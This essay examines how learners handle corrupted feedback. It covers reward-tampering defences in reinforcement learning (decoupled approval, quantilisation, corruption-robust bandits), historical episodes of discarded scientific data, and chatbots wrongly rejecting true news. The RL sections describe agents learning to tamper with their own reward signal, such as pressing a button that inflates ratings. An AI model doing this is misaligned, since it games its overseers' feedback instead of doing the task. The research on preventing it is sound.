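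Fewer reports can be enough if they agree. Suppose there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and the agent observes from each state that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The agent can be sure of these values, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary reinforcement learner would see the 0 only from the first state and the 1 only from the second, so it could not rule out that both are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

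Under these conditions, average regret per step falls to zero for the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward. The proof uses random exploration, and its bound on the learning time grows exponentially with the distance between states, so it shows that the agent can learn but not that it will learn quickly.

Some sources of feedback meet the condition more easily than others. Stories can describe almost any state and reach the agent in many places, and a supervisor can give careful evaluations in the laboratory. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because it mostly reveals the value of states that are easy to reach. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which a robot misperceives a person's actions in one room. Its observations fit the hypothesis that the person likes that room, so it stays there, although the person prefers the other one. The robot fails even though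 it uses the actions only as evidence, because all its evidence comes from the corrupt room.

A majority vote doesn't help if the supervisor is mistaken, because a supervisor who wrongly thinks the robot should stand in the shower will say so in every room. The reports are all wrong for the same reason, like those from the seismometers that share one bad clock.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to individual actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from the rating. Suppose it can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. If the decoupled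 agent currently chooses each action half the time, the ratings it receives average 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about pressing. The button adds 5 to both averages, so working still rates 1 higher.

Uesato and colleagues prove that this method keeps the average update the same as it would be without corruption, provided the corruption adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about. They acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering don't meet this condition. For example, a button that raised only the ratings for pressing buttons would defeat the method. They also assume that the supervisor can judge an action's long-term consequences. In a simulated 3D environment, ordinary agents tampered with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well.

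### Choosing at random among good options

Often the agent has no second source of feedback, but it can still protect itself by optimising less hard, an approach that the researcher Jessica Taylor named quantilisation. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the appeal is that the designers can trust a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it.

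The choice of δ involves a trade-off. A lower threshold gives up some reward, but it lengthens the list, so the agent is less likely to pick a corrupt state. In the easy worlds described above, at least a share 1 − δ of the states are on the list. If q of the N states are corrupt and worth nothing, the agent's average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)N))

This is highest at δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the regret per step to

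1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97 and the list has at least about 32 states. The agent has about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one and otherwise gets a reward of at least 0.97, so its regret is at most 0.06. The two Bayesian agents could have a regret of nearly 1 under the same conditions. The 0.06 bound rises to 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are.

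Randomness helps here only because the corrupt states may be the ones a maximiser would choose. If they were scattered by chance, choosing at random would gain nothing. It also matters whether the agent randomises over states or actions. Suppose one action leads to a sound state with a reward of 0.9, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of ending up in the sound one.

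Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared quantilising agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and with a softmax version that chooses actions more randomly. The table shows the average true reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps each.

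| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in all three grids, so nothing in its data suggested a problem. The quantilising agents did much better on average, but their results varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, as one would expect from an agent that picks a tile and stays. With four goals and one corrupt tile, a random choice gives 0.9 four times in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.72. With one goal, the same calculation gives 0.45, but agents with the two higher thresholds averaged far less. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover these grids,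 because most of their tiles have low rewards.

Outside such simple worlds, an agent usually can't collect reward by standing still. Sampling from high-scoring policies isn't enough there, since they may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a version of quantilisation that samples policies supported by different states, but its guarantee is often weak and they consider the method impractical to compute. They suggest that quantilisation might work well in the boat race, where an agent would have to give up only about 20% of its score to choose among many ways of winning.

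An agent that knows how true reward varies between states can look for corrupt states directly. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, while corrupt rewards differ sharply from those around them. In the paper's two grids, a few tiles showed a reward of 11 when they were worth 6. An ordinary agent went to one of these tiles and earned a true total of 48. An agent that replaced suspicious rewards with cautious estimates based on other states earned 64, as much as one trained on the true rewards, although it needed about twice as many episodes to learn. Like other rejection rules, this method would discount a real but isolated source of high reward and miss a fault that raised rewards smoothly across a whole region.

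### When the adversary has a limited budget

Since 2018, a separate line of research has assumed a limit on the total amount of corruption instead of the number of corrupt states. In the basic problem, an agent chooses one of K options, such as advertisements to show, in each of T rounds and sees only that option's reward. An adversary can alter the rewards by a total of at most C.

Standard bandit methods are fragile because they drop options that do badly at first. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of a bot that keeps triggering an advertisement without clicking on it. To make the agent drop the best advertisement, the bot has to corrupt a number of early rewards that grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of rounds. Once the advertisement is dropped, the agent never sees the evidence that would correct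 the mistake, like a filter that rejects every reading after a jump.

Lykouris and colleagues run several learners at once, some of which the agent consults only rarely. A learner consulted in 1% of rounds meets about 1% of the corruption on average. Corruption therefore affects the rarely consulted learners less, and the agent can use their results to correct the others. The method doesn't require knowing the total amount of corruption, C, but C multiplies its regret bound. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that any method that learns as fast as possible without corruption must, in some cases, have regret that grows at least in proportion to C.

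Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, gave a regret bound in which corruption adds to the usual regret instead of multiplying it. Their method never drops an option for good. It works in stages of increasing length, tries weak options a few times in each, and bases its estimates only on the previous stage, so early corruption can't mislead it for long. The regret is the usual amount plus about KC, where K is the number of options and C is the total corruption. With ten options, a million rounds and C = 100, the usual amount in a hard case is about 3,200 and corruption adds about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The earlier multiplicative bound would exceed a million, which is more than the agent could lose. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*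 (2026), additive bounds have become the standard benchmark.

These adversaries commit to their changes before they see which option the agent picks. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) explains why an adversary that sees the choice first is more dangerous. When true rewards can change from round to round, agents commonly divide each reward by the probability of the action that produced it. If the agent takes an action 1% of the time, its reward is multiplied by 100. An adversary that corrupts the reward only when the agent takes that action can therefore shift the estimate by 100 with one unit of corruption.

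Di and Gu study actions described by d numbers, with rewards that depend linearly on them. Their method limits how much weight any one reward can carry, and its regret is at most about

d√T + dC

No method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. If the adversary must commit before the agent acts, the multiplier on the corruption falls from d to √d, although C then includes changes to the rewards of actions the agent didn't take. Di and Gu's agent has to know C in advance, and the method is too slow to be practical for general sets of actions. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) studies guarantees in which the loss from corruption grows with √C, and proves that the multiplier on √C can grow even when the constant that governs learning without corruption stays bounded.

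Similar results hold when actions also move the agent between states. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) lets the adversary alter both the rewards and the effects of actions. The agent doesn't know C, so it runs several learners that each assume a different value and compares their performance. With finitely many states, its regret grows as √T + C, ignoring other factors. Some earlier bounds contained C² and were useful only when C was below √T. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) cites a matching lower bound for this kind of problem.

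If the adversary corrupts a fixed share ε of the rewards, C grows in proportion to T, and the average loss per round no longer shrinks to zero. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) studies this case. Its agent collects rewards in batches, limits the extreme values in each and updates its estimates once per batch. As data accumulate, the error falls to a level proportional to √ε and stays there. If only the rewards are corrupted and the true rewards may be heavy-tailed, no method can achieve a better dependence on ε. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) had already studied this kind of reward corruption.

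None of these guarantees would help the robot in the shower. Maity and Mitra's method works because faults occur at random, so most of the rewards from every state are sound. In the shower every reward is corrupt, and limiting the extreme values in a batch of ones still gives an average of 1. A corruption budget C doesn't help either, because the shower can add as much as 1 to the reward in every round. C can therefore be as large as T, and a guarantee that the robot will lose no more than √T + T doesn't rule out its losing all the available reward.

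## Scientific observations that were discarded or nearly discarded

Scientists often have to decide whether a surprising result comes from the world or from an instrument. In the episodes below, later evidence shows fairly clearly who was right. Popular accounts of several episodes are wrong, usually because they make the original decision look more careless than it was.

### Lalande's sightings of Neptune

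In May 1795 Michel Lalande was measuring star positions for a catalogue that his uncle, the astronomer Jérôme Lalande, later published. On the evenings of 8 and 10 May he recorded Neptune, 51 years before anyone knew it was a planet. Between the two observations it moved by about three arcminutes, a tenth of the width of the full moon, while a star would have stayed in place.

The notebook leaves some doubt about who discarded the first position, though the usual account is that Lalande did so when he saw that the two positions disagreed. Standish (2002), in *Early Observations and Modern Ephemerides*, quotes marginal notes beside both nights' entries in which an unknown person blamed a swap of altitudes with another star. Neptune and that star had in fact crossed the telescope in a different order on the two nights because Neptune had moved, and the person who wrote the notes took this evidence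 of motion for a copying mistake.

That was a reasonable first guess, because copying mistakes were far more common than unknown planets. But another look on the next clear night would have tested it easily, since a planet would have moved further while a misrecorded star would have stayed in place.

In 1847, after the discovery of Neptune, the astronomer Sears Walker checked whether the planet had earlier been catalogued as a star. The American Philosophical Society's *Stated Meeting, March 5* (1847) records that he calculated where Neptune should have been in May 1795 and listed the nine stars in the printed catalogue that lay near its path. A later survey had not recorded three of them. One of the three was too faint, and another was 17 arcminutes from the path. The third had the right brightness and was only 2 arcminutes away. On 2 February, Walker predicted that this star would be missing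 from the sky. Two days later, a colleague looked for it and found nothing there.

Walker still would not commit himself, because the catalogue had a colon beside the star's position, Lalande's sign that it might be wrong by up to five arcminutes, and a neighbouring entry was doubtful and out of order. If the two entries described the same star, no star was missing. Debarbat (1997), in *Discoveries in the Solar System*, credits the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier with finding both sightings in the notebooks. Walker had worked from the printed catalogue, so the two men may have found different parts of the record.

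Lalande's two sightings of Neptune are sound evidence that it moved, but less useful for calculating its exact orbit. Standish finds both about 8 arcseconds from where modern calculations put Neptune, with an uncertainty of about 4 arcseconds. He suggests that Neptune looked slightly different from a star, which may have made Lalande hesitate before recording the time. He would leave both observations out of a modern orbit calculation if the model of the solar system might be incomplete.

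### Bouvard and the old positions of Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but astronomers had been recording it as a star since 1690. Alexis Bouvard, who was preparing tables of its future positions in Paris, searched for these records. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Bouvard, Alexis* (2008), he found nine more sightings in fifteen volumes of badly written notes by Pierre Lemonnier. Bouvard had about twenty old observations, though historians' totals differ slightly, and forty years of modern ones.

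No orbit would fit both the old and the modern observations of Uranus. In his 1821 preface, which Le Verrier quotes in *Recherches sur les mouvements de la planète Herschel*, Bouvard wrote that tables based on all the observations would fit the modern ones less well than their accuracy warranted, while tables based only on the modern ones would miss the old ones. He used only the modern observations and left future astronomers to find out whether the old ones were inaccurate or some unnoticed outside influence had acted on the planet.

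Bouvard had some reason to doubt the old observations, because they were less accurate than the modern ones and Lemonnier had timed many of his badly. But four astronomers had made them, and Le Verrier thought it implausible that all four had made errors as large as the tables required. Adams adds in *John Couch Adams' account of the discovery of Neptune* that the old observations supported one another, apart from the first, which was more than twenty years older than the rest. Independent mistakes would seldom agree like this.

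The close fit to the modern data was also weak evidence for Bouvard's choice. Le Verrier points out that the fewer observations an astronomer uses, the easier it is to find an orbit that fits them. Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the sun, so the modern observations covered less than half an orbit. Neptune had been speeding Uranus up for several years before 1821 and slowed it down afterwards. An orbit calculated without Neptune could absorb much of the earlier pull but was bound to fail later.

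Within a few years Uranus was falling behind the positions predicted in the tables. By the 1840s it was more than two arcminutes off, and the historian of science William Whewell wrote that it crossed the meridian about eight seconds earlier than the tables implied. Adams concluded that there was no longer enough reason to reject the old observations.

Bouvard had printed the equations for the old observations along with his tables, and Adams took the old errors from those equations when he calculated where an unknown planet might be. Le Verrier also used the old sightings, and Johann Galle found Neptune in 1846 from Le Verrier's prediction. Astronomers could have suspected a planet without the old data, since Adams's first attempt, in 1843, used only modern observations and already gave fairly good agreement. Bouvard had come to believe in an unknown body earlier than most astronomers.

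### The ozone readings that NASA kept

According to a well-known story, a NASA satellite recorded the Antarctic ozone hole for years, but a computer program deleted the low readings as errors, and NASA found the hole only after British scientists published their measurements in May 1985. In the version told among statisticians, robust statistical methods had suppressed the data.

The German statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim could find nobody who knew whether NASA's software had thrown away the low ozone readings over Antarctica, so he asked NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) prints the reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong but kept them. (One Dobson unit is the amount of ozone that would form a pure layer a hundredth of a millimetre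 thick.) McPeters traced the myth that the data had been thrown away to a colleague who had not worked on the processing and gave a wrong answer on a television programme.

The limit had a technical basis, which Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The program converted ultraviolet measurements into ozone amounts using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably convert a measurement far outside that range. No one expected such a measurement either, since models predicted that industrial gases would reduce total ozone by only about 1% per decade.

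NASA's team was about nine months behind, so it processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984. The number of flags over Antarctica jumped. The team considered whether the instrument was failing, since the satellite was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled that out. It then looked for ground measurements. The only suitable data in the public archive came from the South Pole station, which reported about 300 units, while the satellite reported less than 180.

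The South Pole station had long been a trusted source for checking satellites, but its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, and the station later withdrew the data. NASA had checked a surprising reading against a trusted source, as a cautious agent should, but that source was corrupted and its false values looked normal.

The next chance came in October 1984, when new South Pole data agreed with the satellite data. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague, five months before the British paper appeared. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist who had often repeated the popular story himself, concludes in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) that poor communication between research groups was more to blame than too much trust in an algorithm.

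The British station at Halley Bay did not send its ozone data to the public archive. In October 1983, Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British scientists, wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings. That centre did not run the ozone satellites, and there is no record that anyone passed his question to the team that did. Shigeru Chubachi also measured low ozone at a Japanese station in 1982. According to a reader's comment on Schmidt's article, people at a conference told Chubachi to check his calibration.

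Joseph Farman, who led the British work, was less forgiving. In an oral history that another reader quotes there, he says that NASA was flagging about 70% of its October data and that nobody was looking. The team must have studied the readings before submitting the conference summary, which is evidence against his second claim. He adds that at least NASA had not deleted the readings.

The flagged values were also slightly inaccurate. To process them, the team extrapolated linearly from its standard profiles for 250 and 200 units, but later balloon measurements showed that the real profiles had a different shape. The resulting maps were still accurate enough to show a hole over the whole continent. The flag had therefore correctly marked values beyond the limits of the calibration, and keeping the data allowed the team to improve that calibration.

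### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which ran a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 kilometres away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. They seemed to have exceeded the speed of light by about 25 parts in a million. The stated uncertainty was about ten nanoseconds, so the effect was six standard deviations. Noise alone would produce a deviation that large about twice in a billion tries.

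The collaboration did not announce that Einstein was wrong. It declined to interpret the result and asked other physicists to look for mistakes. Most of them expected one, because relativity had passed so many tests. There was also a more direct comparison. In 1987 neutrinos from an exploding star 168,000 light years away had reached Earth within hours of its light. With OPERA's speed advantage, they would have arrived about four years early. (The comparison was not decisive, since those neutrinos had about a thousand times less energy.)

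Justin and Trpin contrast this scepticism with the response to the Higgs boson in 2012. Physicists readily accepted that discovery, although its statistical significance was much lower, because their theory had predicted the particle. OPERA's significance of six standard deviations ruled out random noise, but not a fault that the error estimate had omitted.

OPERA repeated the measurement in the autumn with very short pulses of neutrinos, so that it could match each arrival to its departure. The twenty neutrinos it detected also arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out an error in the statistical matching of long pulses, but both tests relied on the same clock. OPERA had also used blind analysis, which could not reveal a faulty clock.

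Over the winter the collaboration found that an optical fibre carrying the GPS time signal to the detector's main clock was not fully plugged in. The weakened light took longer to trigger the receiving circuit, so the clock ran about 73 nanoseconds late and the neutrinos seemed early by that amount. A second fault, in the clock's oscillator, had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, and together the two faults accounted for the 60 nanoseconds.

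Physicists could check that the loose connector was not just a convenient excuse found after a long search for something wrong. They used cosmic-ray particles that had passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector in the same laboratory. These showed that the two detectors' clocks had disagreed by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 until the end of 2011, but not before or after. Measurements with another detector, ICARUS, then showed that neutrinos from the same beam arrived when light would have. In May 2012 all four detectors in the laboratory, including the repaired OPERA, gave the same result.

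### An ocean that seemed to cool

In 2006 the oceanographers John Lyman, Josh Willis and Gregory Johnson reported that the top 750 metres of the ocean had lost about 3.2 × 10²² joules of heat between 2003 and 2005. That was roughly a fifth of the heat the upper ocean had gained since 1955, although it cooled the water by only about 0.03 °C on average. Most climate scientists expected the ocean to keep warming as greenhouse gases accumulated. Lyman and colleagues had calculated the possible error from measuring too few places, and it was too small to explain the drop.

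Other measurements were inconsistent with the heat loss. Water contracts as it cools, so sea level should have fallen by about four millimetres, but satellites showed it still rising. Melting ice would have had to add much more water than usual to make up the difference. Satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere also showed no matching loss of heat.

In 2007 the same three scientists and a colleague, John Gilson, published a correction. They had found two faults that contributed about equally. Some of the new automatic floats that were spreading through the ocean had paired their temperatures with the wrong depths, which made the water seem too cold. The older probes, which ships drop overboard, read too warm, mainly because the formula that converts falling time into depth was inaccurate.

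The warm bias produced a cooling trend only because the floats were replacing the probes. Suppose one type of instrument reads 0.1 °C too warm and its share of the measurements falls from 60% to 20%. The average then drops by 0.04 °C, even if the water temperature has not changed.

The scientists looked for faults because the result was surprising, and they might have looked less hard if it had shown the expected warming. This is the same risk as checking only the thermometers that read too cold. The correction is more credible because they identified the faulty floats by type and the warm probes by comparison with more accurate instruments, not by whether a reading supported the cooling. It is also more credible because later researchers corrected decades of older probe data, which removed much of an apparent burst of *warming* in the 1970s that had puzzled climate modellers.

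### Millikan's oil drops

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by suspending oil drops between charged plates. If charge comes in units, the charge on every drop should be a whole multiple of the same number, e. The Austrian physicist Felix Ehrenhaft claimed to find charges much smaller than e, so a drop that didn't fit this pattern could be important evidence for his claim.

In a 1910 paper, Millikan disclosed that he had left out one drop with a charge about 30% too low. In 1913 he published results for 58 drops and falsely wrote that this was "not a selected group" but all those he had studied over 60 consecutive days. The historian Gerald Holton examined the notebooks in 1978 and found many more drops. Millikan had commented that one result was beautiful and should be published, and that another was very low and something must be wrong.

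Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian, recalculated Millikan's results in 1981 and found that including the usable drops Millikan had left out hardly changes the value of e. Popular accounts sometimes say that Millikan got the right answer by choosing the drops that supported it, but the selection mainly made his measurements look more consistent than they were. Franklin counted 107 drops from the period that the 58 came from. Millikan had never worked out a charge for more than half of the missing ones. Some had too few timings or had been disturbed by problems such as air currents, but in other cases he seems to have been influenced by the result.

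In 1982, Franklin and William Fairbank reanalyzed Millikan's oil-drop data for evidence of fractional charges. They found strong evidence that charge comes in whole units and no convincing sign of fractional charges.

Millikan's larger error came from the value he used for the viscosity of air, which he needed to calculate a drop's charge from its speed. He reported e, the charge of the electron, as 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, give or take 0.2%. The modern value is 4.803, or 0.6% higher. His viscosity figure was about 0.4% too low, and since e depends on viscosity to the power of 3/2, this lowered every result by about 0.6%. Because the error affected every drop, no selection of drops could have revealed it. Physicists found it around 1930, when X-ray measurements gave a higher value for e.

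### The eclipse plates of 1919

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that starlight passing the edge of the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. A calculation based on Newton's physics gives about half that, 0.87. British astronomers tested this during the eclipse of 29 May 1919 by photographing stars near the sun and comparing their positions with those in photographs of the same stars taken at night. Arthur Eddington went to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil.

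| Telescope | Deflection in the 1920 report | Remeasured in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch lens | 1.98 ± 0.12 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Príncipe, astrographic | 1.61 ± 0.30 | not remeasured |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The figures are in arcseconds. The astronomers based their conclusion on the first two and set aside the third, which was close to the Newtonian value. In 1980 John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that Eddington's enthusiasm for relativity had influenced the choice, and many later accounts say he threw out the plates that disagreed with Einstein.

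The historian Daniel Kennefick has pointed out that Eddington did not analyse the Sobral plates. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, oversaw that work at Greenwich, and he had been sceptical of general relativity. The observers also knew that the astrographic plates were flawed before anyone had measured a deflection. They developed four of them in the early hours after the eclipse and found that the focus had shifted badly, probably because the sun had heated the mirror that fed light into the telescope.

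A change of focus can blur the stars and also enlarge or shrink the whole image, moving stars away from the centre or towards it. The sun's gravity shifts their apparent positions in a similar way. In principle an astronomer can separate the two effects, because enlargement moves stars far from the centre most and gravity moves them least. With only a few blurred stars, the result depends heavily on the astronomer's assumptions. The 1920 report gave 0.93 with the scale calculated from the plates themselves, but about 1.5 with the scale taken from other information.

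In 1979 the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the Sobral plates with a modern machine and a computer. The rejected plates gave 1.55 arcseconds, which agrees with Einstein's value and is two standard errors above the Newtonian one. This supports Dyson's judgement that the original figure was unreliable. Even with that figure included, a plain average of the three 1919 results would have been 1.5, closer to Einstein's value than to Newton's. Still, Dyson made the final decision after seeing the results, and a reader in 1920 could fairly have wanted more evidence. An American team provided it at the 1922 eclipse in Australia, where they measured 1.72 ± 0.11.

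### Stigler's test on old measurements

Single episodes show what can go wrong, but not which method works best on average. To find out, the statistician Stephen Stigler collected sets of 18th- and 19th-century measurements of quantities now known very accurately, including the distance to the sun, the density of the Earth and the speed of light. In *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?* (1977), he applied eleven estimators to each set and compared the results with the modern values.

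The ordinary mean was competitive with much more elaborate estimators, and Stigler recommended a mean that trims 10% of the readings from each end, the lightest trimming he tried. The data had slightly more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, but not enough for stronger protection against them to improve the estimates.

In 1882 Simon Newcomb measured the speed of light by timing it over a round trip of about 7.4 kilometres to the Washington Monument. He made 66 measurements, which Stigler lists as nanoseconds above 24,800. Two are obvious outliers, at −44 and −2, and the rest lie between 16 and 40. The mean of all 66 is 26.2 and the median is 27. Removing the two outliers raises the mean to 27.75, which is still below the true value of about 33.

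Removing the outliers therefore corrects 1.5 nanoseconds of a 6.8-nanosecond error. Most of the remaining error is a bias shared by all the readings, like the error of a common clock. Removing the outliers also halves the standard error, from 1.3 to about 0.6 nanoseconds, so the estimate is better but its standard error is more misleading. The true value is now 8 standard errors away instead of 5.

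Critics objected that this bias makes comparison with true values a poor test of estimators. If a bias of 5 nanoseconds affects every method, the differences between methods are small by comparison, and an estimator may score well only because its own error cancels some of the bias. In Newcomb's data, the outliers and the bias are both on the low side, so deleting the outliers helps. Had the outliers been high, they would have pulled the mean towards the true value, and the least robust method would have come out best. In 1982 David Rocke, George Downs and Alan Rocke re-examined the question with other scientific data and made a stronger case for robust estimators.

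The objection seems right about ranking estimators, but it does not weaken Stigler's evidence that shared biases were common and often did more harm than outliers. Robust estimators are useful, but a scientist with time for only one more precaution would often do better to measure the same thing with a different instrument.

### What separated good rejections from bad ones

| Data in doubt | Evidence of a fault, apart from the surprising result | Verdict |
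|---|---|---|
| Lalande's star positions | none | sound |
| Old positions of Uranus | poorer instruments, some careless timing | sound |
| Low ozone readings | outside the calibrated range | sound, but imprecise |
| OPERA's neutrinos | loose fibre, confirmed by another detector | faulty |
| Ocean temperatures | wrong depths, disagreement between instruments | faulty |
| Millikan's unpublished drops | for some drops only | little effect on the result |
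| Sobral astrographic plates | change of focus, seen the same night | unreliable |

A general reason to doubt the observations was not enough to justify discarding them. Bouvard knew that the old observations were inaccurate, and NASA knew that its low readings were outside the calibrated range, but neither had found a fault that would produce an error of the right size and direction. Careless timing could explain scattered errors in Lemonnier's positions, but not a consistent pattern in the errors of several astronomers. The loose fibre, by contrast, would make the neutrinos seem early by a particular amount, which another detector could confirm.

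Surprise was still useful for deciding where to look. Physicists were right to doubt the neutrino result before anyone found the fibre fault, and the oceanographers would probably have taken longer to find their faults if sea level had been falling. The mistake in 1795 was to accept a plausible guess about a slip instead of looking again.

An observer's reputation was a poor guide to whether his observations were usable. Standish compares Lalande, a competent observer, with Abram Robertson, who recorded stars at Oxford in 1811. Robertson timed each star as it passed five wires. For a month, the first and last times always added up to exactly the same total as the second and fourth, and to exactly twice the middle time. Real timings then had errors of more than half a second, so this exact agreement shows that Robertson invented many of his. Yet the timings he did not invent seem legitimate,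 as do measurements from a 1780 expedition to Maine, whose leader, Samuel Williams, set up outside the path of the total eclipse he had come to see. Standish judges these usable for some purposes and would leave Lalande's out.

Keeping the data made most of these mistakes reversible. Adams could use Bouvard's equations, NASA could reprocess its flagged readings, and Greenwich could remeasure sixty-year-old plates. Franklin could correct the popular story about Millikan only because the notebooks survived. Historians can recognise a wrongly rejected observation only if somebody kept it, so the record is biased and nobody knows how many others were lost.

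## Language models that reject true reports or accept broken ones

A language model gets its information about the world from the text it was trained on and from whatever a user, a search engine or another program later gives it. When the two disagree, at least one is wrong or out of date. Models have rejected true news and have also passed on readings that were visibly broken.

### Two true reports that models rejected

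In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release, and the model would not accept that the year was 2025. Its training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Karpathy wrote that when he gave it articles and images from 2025, it replied that he had made them with AI to trick it, and it listed details in thumbnail pictures as evidence that they were fake. He then realised that web search was off. When he turned it on, the model conceded that he had been right.

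On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, *Wired*'s executive editor, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT also blamed the "confusion" on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

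Some suspicion was reasonable. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that some widely shared pictures of Maduro under guard came from Google's AI tools. The finding makes those pictures unreliable as evidence, but it doesn't count against the capture, which the White House had confirmed.

### Why a training cutoff makes true news look false

The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a training cutoff of September 2024, so it had learned from no text written after that month. If the United States had captured Maduro before the cutoff, the training text would almost certainly have mentioned it, so the lack of any mention would be strong evidence that it hadn't happened. But the text could not have mentioned a capture in 2026 whether or not it happened, so ChatGPT was wrong to treat the lack of any mention as evidence about 2026.

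Gemini 3 seems to have started from a prior that the year was still 2024. Suppose a model gives a 0.1% probability that it is already 2025, and assumes that a user in 2025 would show it a 2025 article half the time, while a user in 2024 would forge one 1% of the time. After seeing such an article, the model should raise its probability of 2025 to only about 5%. With a prior of 90%, the same article would raise it to 99.8%. The 90% prior is far more sensible, because companies usually release a model months after its training data end, and people then use it for a year or more.

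As with Mrs Stewart's card guesses, more evidence from the same source would not necessarily have helped. A model that counts each new article as further proof of a trick becomes more distrustful with every article it sees. Search results were better evidence because Karpathy did not control them.

ChatGPT also answered correctly once it searched the web, when the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked it the same question on 5 January. CJR argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the earlier failure was probably in the decision about whether to search. Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots use automated systems to decide which questions need it. Perplexity's spokesman told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and therefore used less computation to answer it. This was the wrong response,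 because a surprising report is a reason to look again.

Marcus instead blames the models, which he thinks are inevitably stuck in the past. He found the error gone a couple of hours later and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. But a model with a knowledge cutoff doesn't have to deny later events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about events after their cutoffs, and the share of questions they declined to answer ranged from 13% for one small model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper attributes this range to differences in how developers train models to handle uncertainty.

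### When a document contradicts the model's memory

In controlled experiments, models accept false documents more often than they reject true ones. Earlier studies disagreed about how often models accept false documents. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the document about 96% of the time.

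Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers had mixed up three situations. In the first, a model reads a document and answers. In the second, it commits to an answer before seeing a document that contradicts it. In the third, its instructions specify which source to use. Both older studies fall under the first, and Jeripity Venkata attributes their different results to the quality of the documents. Longpre and colleagues had replaced a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the text still fitted the original answer, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the false answer. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata's experiment did not compare the two kinds of passage.

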